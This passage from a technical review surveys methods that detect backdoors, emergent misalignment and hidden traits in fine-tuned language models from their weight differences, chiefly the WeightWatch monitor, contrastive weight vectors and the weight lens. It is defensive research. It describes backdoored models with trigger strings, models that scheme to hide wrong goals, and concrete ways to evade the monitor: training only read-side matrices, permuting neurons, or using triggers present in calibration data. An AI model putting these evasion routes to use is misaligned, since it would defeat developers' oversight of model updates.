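2. Take the SVD of each ΔW and keep the 20 output directions u with the largest singular values. A model with 32 layers has 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280 of them.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, measure the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of that layer's 40 directions, and record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
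4. Measure the same cosines for each new input, and flag the input if any token falls outside any recorded range by more than 0.01.
5. Widen the range to include the new value.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, one of the directions was (1, 0), and ordinary tokens had cosines with it between −0.1 and 0.2. A token with the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6, so it raises an alarm. A cosine below −0.1 would raise one too, because the SVD doesn't fix the sign of a direction. After the alarm for (3, 4), the range widens to −0.1 to 0.6, and the same input would pass the next time. An operator who wants to catch repeated attacks therefore has to leave the range unchanged after a confirmed attack.

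The full version keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own and leaves out the last three layers because they caused numerical problems. In a model with 7 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per activation, checking 1,280 directions takes about 5 million multiplications per token, less than 0.1% of the model's own computation.

Activations alone can also provide directions to watch, but usually only if the data contains enough examples of the hidden behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan showed this on a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. A principal component analysis of its activations separated prompts with the string from prompts without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and calculating it required no triggered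 prompts. The monitor watches all the directions it takes from the weight difference, so no one has to know in advance which one will matter.

### How many ordinary conversations it needs

With 1,280 ranges, an ordinary input has many chances to cause a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan derive a limit on how often this happens. Suppose n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction and another ordinary input arrives. If all n come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one has it with probability 1/n. The same is true of the lowest value, so the new input falls outside the range with probability 2/n. The chance of an alarm in at least one of t directions can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances:

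false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

For t = 1,280, the bound is 2,560/n, which is 10% with 25,600 ordinary inputs and 1% with 256,000. The full version leaves out three layers, which reduces the number of directions to 1,160, but it uses separate ranges for the user and the model, which brings the number of ranges to 2,320. It would need 464,000 inputs for a 1% bound.

The measured false-alarm rates were much lower than the bound. For the backdoor experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations from the public collections WildChat and UltraChat, and held out a tenth of them to count false alarms. With the other 45,000 used to set the ranges, even the simpler formula gives a bound of 5.7%, but the measured rate was usually between 0.2% and 1%. The bound adds up the chances of a false alarm in every direction as if no two coincided, but a strange input probably falls outside several ranges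 at once. The 0.01 margin also lowers the rate. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the flag rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of conversations, as the formula predicts.

The calculation assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration set. A moderate change in inputs raised the false positive rate only slightly. On 1,000 prompts from a third collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, four of the test models had false positive rates of 0.7% to 1.3%, compared with 0.5% to 0.84% on the held-out conversations. A new product feature that changes what users ask for could have a larger effect. A developer also has to record new ranges after every update, because a new weight difference has new directions. The developer can do this before release by running stored conversations through the new version.

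### Results on backdoored models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on language models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Five were published LoRA models, each with a different kind of trigger. Another 45 were checkpoints from Zhong and Raghunathan's own nine full fine-tuning runs. The last five came from a competition in which participants had to find secret strings that unlocked harmful answers (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The organisers had planted these strings by poisoning the human feedback used to train the models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

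| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
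| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | Below 1% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | Below 1% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | Below 1% |
| PPO | Secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

In most of these setups, the operator could have blocked nearly every attack before the model generated any text. The exception is the LoRA model that responded to any one of three words, where the monitor flagged only 66.67% of triggered completions. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of those words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration conversations. Ordinary users were in effect activating the backdoor while the monitor recorded its normal ranges.

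They tested this explanation by training a similar model with three rare words, "BadMagic", "DeadSecret" and "RichDuck". The share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.70%. The percentages fit a test set of 99 prompts, which would mean the new words added only three flagged completions by the end. Common words can therefore be only part of the explanation. Backdoors with alternative triggers were also the hardest to catch in the fully fine-tuned models, which suggests that several triggers make detection harder.

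An earlier version of the paper reported much weaker results for full fine-tuning. The monitor flagged 56% of completions when the trigger required two words together and 73% when either word was enough. The results for the PPO models are identical in both versions, so the difference probably comes from how Zhong and Raghunathan trained their own backdoored models. In one training run of the earlier models, the share of flagged completions rose from 8% at step 200 to 79% at step 300, then fell to 17% at step 400, so a good detection rate on one version of a model doesn't guarantee a good rate on the next.

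An alarm also doesn't prove that a backdoor works. In an earlier single-word run, the monitor flagged every triggered completion at steps 100 and 200, although the backdoors took hold only around step 250. The model had apparently learned to react to the word before it learned to comply. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found something similar when they trained control models on prompts that contained a trigger but had normal answers. For three of their five backdoors, the matrices that read from the residual stream responded strongly to the trigger in the control model too. They did not run WeightWatch on these controls, but the result is a good reason to test what a flagged input makes the model do.

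### Comparison with two other detectors

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two other ways of flagging inputs. One, the activation-difference method, runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and measures the length of the difference between their middle-layer activations just before the answer begins. It flags the prompt if this length is greater than it is for 98% of ordinary prompts. Unlike WeightWatch, this method has to run the base model on every input.

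*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a method that uses only text. It starts with a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to hack a government database. It adds the user's input to this request and samples several answers. If the input contains a trigger, the model becomes much more likely to comply, so BEAT flags inputs that greatly change the opening words of the answers.

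The table compares the detectors on the five PPO models, with at most 2% false positives on ordinary conversations. The last column gives the share of trigger-free harmful prompts that the activation-difference method flagged.

| Model | WeightWatch | BEAT | Activation difference | Activation difference, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 0% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
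| trojan3 | 100% | 1% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 0% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 17% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the activation-difference method flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. The training that planted the backdoor also taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and both effects changed their activations. The method measures only the length of the activation difference, which combines the two effects, but measuring along separate directions can distinguish them.

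BEAT's failure is surprising, because Yi and colleagues reported an average AUC above 0.996. The difference is partly due to the ordinary inputs used in each test. Yi and colleagues used 100 short UltraChat prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan's mixture included jailbreak attempts and instructions such as "summarise the passage above". Adding that instruction to a harmful request leads the model to write a harmless summary instead of refusing, which looks like the effect of a trigger. Even a few such inputs can make a detector miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. If 5% of ordinary inputs scored above every triggered one and the rest scored below, the AUC would be 0.95, but a threshold with 2% false positives would catch none of the triggered inputs.

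Zhong and Raghunathan also report a somewhat better set of BEAT results, in which it caught 32% of attacks on trojan3 but less than 3% on trojan1, trojan2 and trojan4. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found BEAT unreliable. In tests on five other models, BEAT had a detectable signal on only one, where it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate. The paper attributes this to the use of small models without safety training, which may not refuse the harmful request in the first place. BEAT's advantage is that it works for a customer who can only exchange text with a model, whereas WeightWatch needs the weights and activations.

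### Topics a model was trained to forget

A trigger string is a narrow target, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch on a broader change called unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. They checked whether WeightWatch would flag questions about the removed content in three models that had undergone unlearning.

| Content removed | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
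|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

The directions can therefore reveal more than fixed strings, though the 36% result shows they may miss most questions on a topic. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because Zhong and Raghunathan had another language model remove conversations about the unlearned content from the calibration set. The developer who performed the unlearning could do the same, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know what to remove.

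### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The most extreme inputs can also help an auditor find out what a model learned during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran a million conversations through each one and, for every direction, collected the 30 with the highest cosines and the 30 with the lowest. They then had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what ten conversations from each end had in common, and searched these descriptions for keywords.

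Mathematics appeared in 5.1% of the descriptions for Llama, 1.7% for Qwen and 1.1% for OLMo. Refusals appeared in 5.7% for both Llama and Qwen but only 1.6% for OLMo. Only Qwen's descriptions mentioned politics, in six cases, and some of its extreme conversations concerned Chinese ideology. A more unexpected topic was writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Because all three models processed the same conversations, these differences must come from the models. However, the keyword counts are rough. For example, "space" matched 13% of OLMo's descriptions but may often have meant blank characters.

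Zhong and Raghunathan then checked some of the findings against the models' behaviour. They gave the models 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, without asking for step-by-step working, and 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate. They report that the answers confirmed both spontaneous step-by-step reasoning and the use of emojis. In their example, Qwen's birthday message ends in a long string of gift emojis, while Llama's has none.

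OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check more directly. They had a language model classify 3,000 of the examples that OLMo learned to imitate.

| Topic | Share of training examples | Matching directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem solving | 7.7% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 16 |
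| Midjourney | 0.13% | 3 |

The Midjourney finding was correct, even though only about four of the 3,000 examples involved Midjourney. But the number of directions is a poor guide to the amount of training data. Marketing had five times as many examples as refusals but far fewer directions, possibly because the base model could already write marketing copy but had to learn when to refuse.

An auditor can also misinterpret a direction by reading only its most extreme conversation. Zhong and Raghunathan's post *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, based on their first version, reported many marketing-related directions in OLMo, but that analysis used only the single most extreme conversation at each end of a direction. For one direction in Llama, the most extreme conversation was about Chinese political theory, but most of the ten that GPT-5.1 read were about programming, Japanese and other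 unrelated subjects. The post also calls the method coarse, since one direction may combine several behaviours.

### What the monitor misses

WeightWatch treats anything in the calibration conversations as normal, so it can't flag a trigger that was already in use when it recorded its ranges. It also can't flag a trigger that nobody uses. An audit of stored conversations has the same limitation, so Zhong and Raghunathan say that theirs could neither prove nor rule out a backdoor in the three public models.

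Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked 72,558 vocabulary words by how strongly they activated WeightWatch's directions in six backdoored models. The highest-ranked trigger word came 625th in one model and 30,565th in another. The directions may respond clearly to a trigger in a real attack but be of little help in guessing it beforehand.

The method also needs the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the SVD of the fine-tuned weights directly, with slightly narrower ranges that raised the false positive rate to about 10%. This caught every attack on two of the five PPO models, but only 45% and 43% on two others and 7% on the last, which is worse than flagging 10% of inputs at random. They suspect that patterns left over from the random starting weights obscure the changes from fine-tuning, and that subtracting the base model removes those patterns.

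Even with the base model, WeightWatch can detect changes only in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a backdoor, which made a model talk about whales, by training only the matrices that read from the stream. The backdoor worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but ΔW was exactly zero in every matrix WeightWatch examines, so there were no directions to monitor. An update could also go undetected without an attacker, because some LoRA users train only the query and value matrices, which read from the stream. Before relying on the monitor, an operator should check which matrices the update changed.

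An attacker could also reorder the neurons inside each feed-forward block, which would fill ΔW with noise without changing the model's outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness but note that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the tampering.

A more serious uncertainty for a developer checking its own updates is how well the method works when the harmful change is a small part of a large update. In Zhong and Raghunathan's own fine-tuning runs, at least half the training examples contained all or part of a trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, so such models may be unusually easy to monitor. In a broad update, the 20 main directions of each matrix could all reflect legitimate changes. The Midjourney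 result suggests that a rare topic can still leave a trace, but it involved only three directions. A better test would mix backdoor examples into a large ordinary fine-tuning set at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and measure how many attacks the monitor catches at each level.

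## Comparing an update with the weight direction of a known behaviour

WeightWatch finds directions in the update itself, so an auditor still has to work out what each one means. A developer who already knows which behaviour to worry about can instead train a copy of the model to show that behaviour, record how the weights change, and check whether later updates change them in a similar way. The comparison with reference updates that worked so well for Bao and colleagues used this approach.

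### Subtracting two fine-tuned models

The idea goes back to task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. A task vector is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning on one task. Adding several task vectors to a base model could improve it at several tasks at once, and subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that task. When four tasks formed an analogy ("A is to B as C is to D"), combining the vectors of three could improve performance on the fourth without any data from it.

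A task vector also contains everything else the model picked up from the examples, such as their subject, format and length. Fierro and Roger, in work presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, try to remove these extras with contrastive weight vectors. They make one in four steps:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that demands a trait, such as sycophancy, and save the answers.
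2. Do the same with a system prompt that demands the opposite.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts so that the copies have to learn the trait itself.
4. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first copy's.

Both copies start from the same base model, so its weights cancel and the result, w, is the difference between the two updates. To compare a later update τ with w, we write the entries of each as one long list and calculate the cosine between the two lists, as we do for two steps of a training path.

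Suppose a model has three weights. Training towards the trait changes them by (6, 2, 3), and training towards the opposite changes them by (6, −1, −1). The first weight changes by the same amount in both, perhaps because both sets of answers are short. Subtracting the second change from the first gives w = (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. The table compares three later updates, each of length 13, with w and with the plain task vector (6, 2, 3).

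| Later update | Cosine with the task vector | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 4) | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| (12, 4, −3) | 0.78 | 0 |
| (12, −3, −4) | 0.59 | −0.38 |

The task vector has a high cosine with all three updates because they all change the first weight. Only w shows that the first update moves towards the trait, the third moves towards its opposite, and the second moves towards neither.

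Subtraction removes only what the two sets of answers have in common, so the sets should match in everything except the trait. They can easily differ by accident, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. A contrastive vector made from the unmatched answers would probably have encoded length as well as risk.

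### Why a small cosine can matter

The first update in the table contains all of w, but its cosine is only 0.38 because it also contains a large unrelated change. If the unrelated change had norm 100 instead of 12, the cosine would fall to 0.05. A developer can also record the projection, τ · w / ‖w‖, which measures how far the update moves along w and is 5 in both cases. But the projection grows with the overall size of the update, so it needs a separate normal range for each learning rate and length of training.

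A cosine of 0.05 can be far larger than chance would produce. With n weights, the squared cosines between a direction and the n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. This is 0.58 for three weights, 0.001 for a million and 0.00003 for a billion. With a million weights, a cosine of 0.05 is therefore about 50 times the typical random value.

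Updates from real training are not random, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much more probability Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to a set of misaligned answers than to a matching set of aligned ones, and calculated the weight direction that would increase this margin fastest. The table gives the cosine between that direction and the first training step on several kinds of data.

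| First training step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code that no longer fits its prompts | 0.0316 |

Every step based on real text has a cosine thousands of times the random value, and harmless chat scores higher than insecure code. The finished updates of three broadly misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. This comparison is inexact because a finished update combines many steps, but it shows that a developer needs to judge an update against the usual cosine of harmless updates, not against chance.

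The two training datasets also need similar content. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, the version without the teaching context moved the model further towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The average difference was only about 7% of the movement the two datasets had in common, too small to notice if their content had been less closely matched.

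The highest cosine to expect may be low too. Nikolich and colleagues found that changing only the seed can greatly change an update's direction, so a second adapter that had learned exactly the behaviour in w might still have a low cosine with w.

### A test on emergent misalignment

Fierro and Roger tested the method on models fine-tuned on either datasets that cause emergent misalignment or control datasets. They made "evil" weight vectors from two sources, the emergent-misalignment datasets and answers to personality questions. With a few exceptions, an update's cosine similarity with the evil vector showed whether the update came from a misalignment dataset or a control dataset.

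The personality vector is the harder test because it comes from a different kind of data than the updates it is used to detect. A vector made from one set of bad advice may detect an update trained on another set partly because the two sets are similar in style.

There is also evidence that contrastive vectors capture the intended trait. Fierro and Roger changed traits such as sycophancy by adding these vectors to a model's weights or subtracting them. On questions unlike those used to make the vector, this often worked better than adding a direction to the model's activations. They suggest it works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the effects of separate changes roughly add up.

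The main attraction for monitoring is that comparing an update with a trait's weight direction could reveal a bad trait before any input has triggered it. A behavioural test finds the trait only if one of its questions brings it out. An activation monitor, such as the one Nghiem and colleagues use to track seven trait directions, needs inputs that produce the relevant activations.

Fierro and Roger call the evidence for their monitor preliminary and doubt that a developer could act on a single, possibly unreliable number for "evilness". They used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning, which is a drawback for a developer such as Cursor that updates all of a model's weights. Reinforcement learning may also make monitoring harder because its updates can point in a very different direction from imitation updates. Comparing an update with a vector made by imitation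 might therefore barely reveal a trait learned through rewards.

### Whether the direction turns when behaviour changes

A developer can also watch how the learned direction changes during a run. This is easiest with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose B and A are single vectors, so each matrix's update has one input direction and one output direction. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter with less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model and still recovered 73–90% of a full fine-tune's improvement on reasoning tests.

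In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter to produce emergent misalignment. They reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, with a matching transition in the model's behaviour. If this pattern holds generally, developers could use such a turn to decide when to test a model.

Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, saving the adapter every five steps. At each step t, they calculated the cosine between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t), where v is the adapter vector. These differences point from the current vector to the previous and next saved ones. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses completely. They left out points where the vector had moved by less than 0.0035, because the direction of such a small movement is mostly noise.

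The cosine spiked suddenly around step 200 of the first round of risky advice, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. Another language model judged behaviour from the model's answers to eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times. The later rounds had no comparable single spike. In those rounds, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the advice was safe or risky, and the swings grew larger from one round to the next.

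This refutation is weaker than it first appears because Rao and colleagues compare a spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter. They also studied the turns in only one model, mainly with financial advice. Still, sharp turns are also common in ordinary training, as Singh and colleagues found in ResNet-50, so a turn alone is poor evidence that a model has become misaligned.

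### Finding a hidden trait with the weight lens

A contrastive vector works only for a trait that someone thought to train. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the weight lens, which instead searches thousands of words for the one that best matches an update.

Amjith and colleagues tested the method on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently meaningless data. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model in its system prompt to love cats and had it continue random number sequences. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on 100,000 of the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

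The lens first gives each candidate word a direction. It takes the base model's activation for the word, averaged over four short phrases such as "This is a cat", subtracts the average for the other candidates, and scales the result to length 1. The score of a word with direction d is

s = ‖dᵀΔW₁‖² + ‖dᵀΔW₂‖² + …

where the sum covers the matrices that write to the residual stream in nine of the later layers. A high score means that the update can produce a large output along the word's direction. For the update with 4 and 3 on its diagonal, a word with direction (1, 0) scores 16, one with (0, 1) scores 9, and one with (0.6, 0.8) scores 2.4² + 2.4² = 11.52. Squaring removes the sign, so ΔW and −ΔW give every word the same score.

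Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words for 30 students, five for each of three animals and three colours. The correct word was in the top ten for all 30 students and came first for 24, including 14 of the 15 colour students. Of the other six, one teal student had "turquoise" first and all five cat students had "kitten" first. The colours are a useful test because they hardly showed when Amjith and colleagues used the students to guide an image generator, so someone checking only the images would have missed them.

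Questioning the students worked less well than the lens. With 30 candidates for each student, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. The best ranking based on the probabilities of the students' answers did so for 17, but it needed other students for comparison. With only the base model for comparison, it did so for five.

Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no hidden trait, so Amjith and colleagues also trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt. They compared each word's score with its average and standard deviation among the neutral students and used the largest difference as an alarm score. For the English words, the alarm score separated 54 students with traits from the neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000. A developer could make the same comparison by training a few adapters on harmless data.

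The lens worked less well on students whose teachers hated the trait. The trait ranked in the top three for all 19 students whose teachers loved it, but no higher than 17th for the 19 whose teachers hated it. For those students, words such as "coward" and "stressful" came first. When Amjith and colleagues included phrases such as "hate owl" among 90 candidates and scored all the layers, the exact phrase came first for 11 of the 19. So the lens can detect an attitude as well as a subject if the right phrase is on the list. A tendency to cheat on software tests may have no obvious phrase, and the study did not include traits of that kind.

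### From obvious misconduct to subtler kinds

A developer can easily write examples of blatant misconduct, but the misconduct it most needs to detect may be subtle. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that a contrastive vector might capture only the kind of misalignment that people can recognise. In that case, whether the vector helps detect subtle misconduct depends on whether subtle and blatant misconduct change the weights in similar ways.

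Obvious kinds of harm do seem to have something in common. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights linked to one harmful subject before fine-tuning on another, which often reduced the resulting emergent misalignment. Nadaf compared a model's activations when it read the same answer attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The main directions of difference in four subject areas overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

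However, removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect, and about 27% of answers were still misaligned. Training apparently produced the same behaviour through other weight changes. A monitor that looks for an activation direction in the weights, as the weight lens does, could miss these changes. A contrastive vector comes from actual weight changes, so it may include some of them, but Nadaf did not test one.

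*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the closest test of subtle misconduct. It compares bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, with insecure code, whose examples contain security flaws but no comments revealing them. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones to get a "persona" direction, then measured how strongly each weight update pointed along it. The table gives this measurement for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, as a multiple of the value for a random update of the same size.

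| Training method | Insecure code | Secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.3% |

With LoRA, the measure distinguished training on insecure code from training on secure code, so a direction based on general misconduct can detect training data whose harm is hidden. It could not distinguish them with full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned model also gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. The measure therefore matched broad misalignment in both cases.

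The persona direction did not reflect the narrower harm of insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64, broadly misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, and the cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction fell from 0.17 to 0.05. But the rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. An alarm based on the persona direction would have been less likely to go off as the model wrote more insecure code. Users of a coding tool most need it to write secure code, so a contrastive vector made from insecure and secure code would suit its developer better than a general "evil" vector.

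A low reading also doesn't prove that a model will behave well. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, in all three training seeds, while steering in random directions caused no increase. Evidently, a model can become misaligned in ways other than moving along the persona direction.

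These experiments used directions from activations, so they test Fierro and Roger's method only indirectly. A direct test would make a weight vector from blatant misconduct and compare it with updates that teach increasingly subtle misconduct. Each update would have a harmless control on the same subject.

Such a test would still cover only behaviour that training puts into the weights. Fierro and Roger concede that their method would miss misconduct that a model reasons its way to while running, if training had not encouraged a misaligned persona. They expect this to become a serious problem mainly with widely superintelligent systems. Before then, they argue, most serious misalignment would leave some trace in the weights, for example when training gradually gives a model slightly wrong goals that it then hides to keep them. None of the experiments above tested such a model.

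## Training a network to predict a model's properties from its weights

The detectors in the previous sections use measurements or directions that people designed, such as the spectral features of a weight difference. A second network can instead learn which patterns in the weights matter. Researchers collect many trained models, known as a model zoo, and label each with a property, such as its accuracy, its training data or whether it has a backdoor. They then train the second network, often called a metanetwork, to predict the label from the weights. Each model is one training example, so a zoo with 10,000 examples usually takes 10,000 training runs, which is why most zoos contain small networks.

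### The first large zoos

*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) trained 16,000 image networks with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, randomly varying the dataset, the optimiser and other settings. Its metanetworks predicted most of these settings from the weights fairly accurately, although batch size was difficult. They could still predict a lot from only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The starting weights, the activation function and the optimiser were generally easier to identify than the training data. This is a drawback for monitoring, where the goal is usually to find out what a model learned from its data.

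In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 120,000 even smaller networks, each with 4,970 weights, on four image datasets. Their best predictor of accuracy used only 56 numbers: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases (constants added to a unit's input) in each of four layers. Its R² was between 0.984 and 0.993, so its squared error was at most 1.6% of the squared error from always guessing the average accuracy. But many of the networks were stuck near chance, so part of the task was just to separate failed networks from working ones.

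The predictors also worked on datasets they had not seen, though less well. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. τ was 0.85 to 0.93 for new networks trained on the same dataset and 0.60 to 0.80 for networks trained on a different one. For 216 much larger ResNets, τ was only 0.28 to 0.59, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 when those ResNets were ranked by their training accuracy.

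### Different weights, same function

Reordering hidden units changes a network's weights but not its outputs, which is a basic difficulty for a metanetwork that receives raw weights. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units:

y = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

If we list the two incoming weights and then the two outgoing ones, this network is (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the hidden units gives (−1, 2, 5, 3). Every position in the list now holds a different number, but both networks output 6 for x = 1 and 5 for x = −1. A layer with 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orders, and a metanetwork that treats them as unrelated has to learn their equivalence from examples.

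This matters most for models trained from separate random starts, since fine-tuning rarely reorders units. For LoRA adapters, the difficulty is that many pairs of B and A have the same product. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

because M and M⁻¹ cancel. Suppose r = 1, B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (8, 6). With M = 2, the factors become (6, 8) and (4, 3), but their product is the same matrix, with rows (24, 18) and (32, 24). At higher ranks, M can also mix the columns of B with one another.

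### Removing the ambiguity

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which trains the metanetwork on copies of each model with the units reordered and the label unchanged. Han and colleagues' survey also describes blending the weights of two models to create extra examples, usually after matching up the models' units. Augmentation works with any metanetwork, but training can include only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so predictions may still change when the units are reordered.

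A second remedy is to design the metanetwork so that the order of units within a layer cannot affect its prediction. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) builds on earlier work that turns a model into a graph, with a node for each unit and a connection for each weight. The metanetwork repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours, combined in a way that does not depend on their order. Extra labels mark each node's layer, so the metanetwork doesn't treat units in different layers as interchangeable. For LoRA, a metanetwork called GLNet similarly has layers designed to account for the fact that different pairs of B and A can produce the same weight update.

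The 56 statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used don't depend on the order of the units either, but they discard information that affects accuracy. Randomly shuffling all the weights within a layer would usually ruin the network, but it would leave the layer's mean, variance and percentiles unchanged, so the predictor would predict the same accuracy for the shuffled network as for the original.

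The third remedy is to convert all equivalent sets of weights into the same standard version, called a canonical form, before giving them to the metanetwork. For the tiny network, we could sort the hidden units by their incoming weights, which turns both lists into (−1, 2, 5, 3). Sorting is fragile when two units have nearly equal incoming weights, because a slight change can reverse their order. For LoRA, the SVD is a more natural canonical form.

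### W2T, a metanetwork for LoRA adapters

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, use this canonical form to predict what an adapter learned and how well it performs. Their method processes each adapter in five steps:

1. Factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, as in the shortcut for finding an adapter's singular values.
2. Take the SVD of the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ, which gives ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
3. Calculate U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Their columns are the output and input directions of BA, and Σ holds its singular values.
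4. Turn each output direction, input direction and singular value into one token.
5. Feed the tokens to a small transformer, which combines them first within each matrix and then across the whole adapter.

In the example with r = 1, both factorisations give the output direction (0.6, 0.8), the input direction (0.8, 0.6) and the singular value 50. A fixed sign rule determines whether to use a pair of directions or their negatives. Equal singular values would still leave some ambiguity, but they are unlikely in a trained adapter. The shortcut reduced the median time for one decomposition from 73 milliseconds to 0.8 milliseconds.

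Han, Neri and colleagues tested W2T on three collections of rank-8 adapters, two for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the AUC for predicting attributes of each adapter's training data.

| Training data for each adapter | Attributes to predict | Adapters | W2T | GLNet | Best metanetwork using raw B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
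| 21 photographs of one celebrity | 40 facial attributes | 10,177 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One photograph of a bird | 312 bird attributes | 11,788 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
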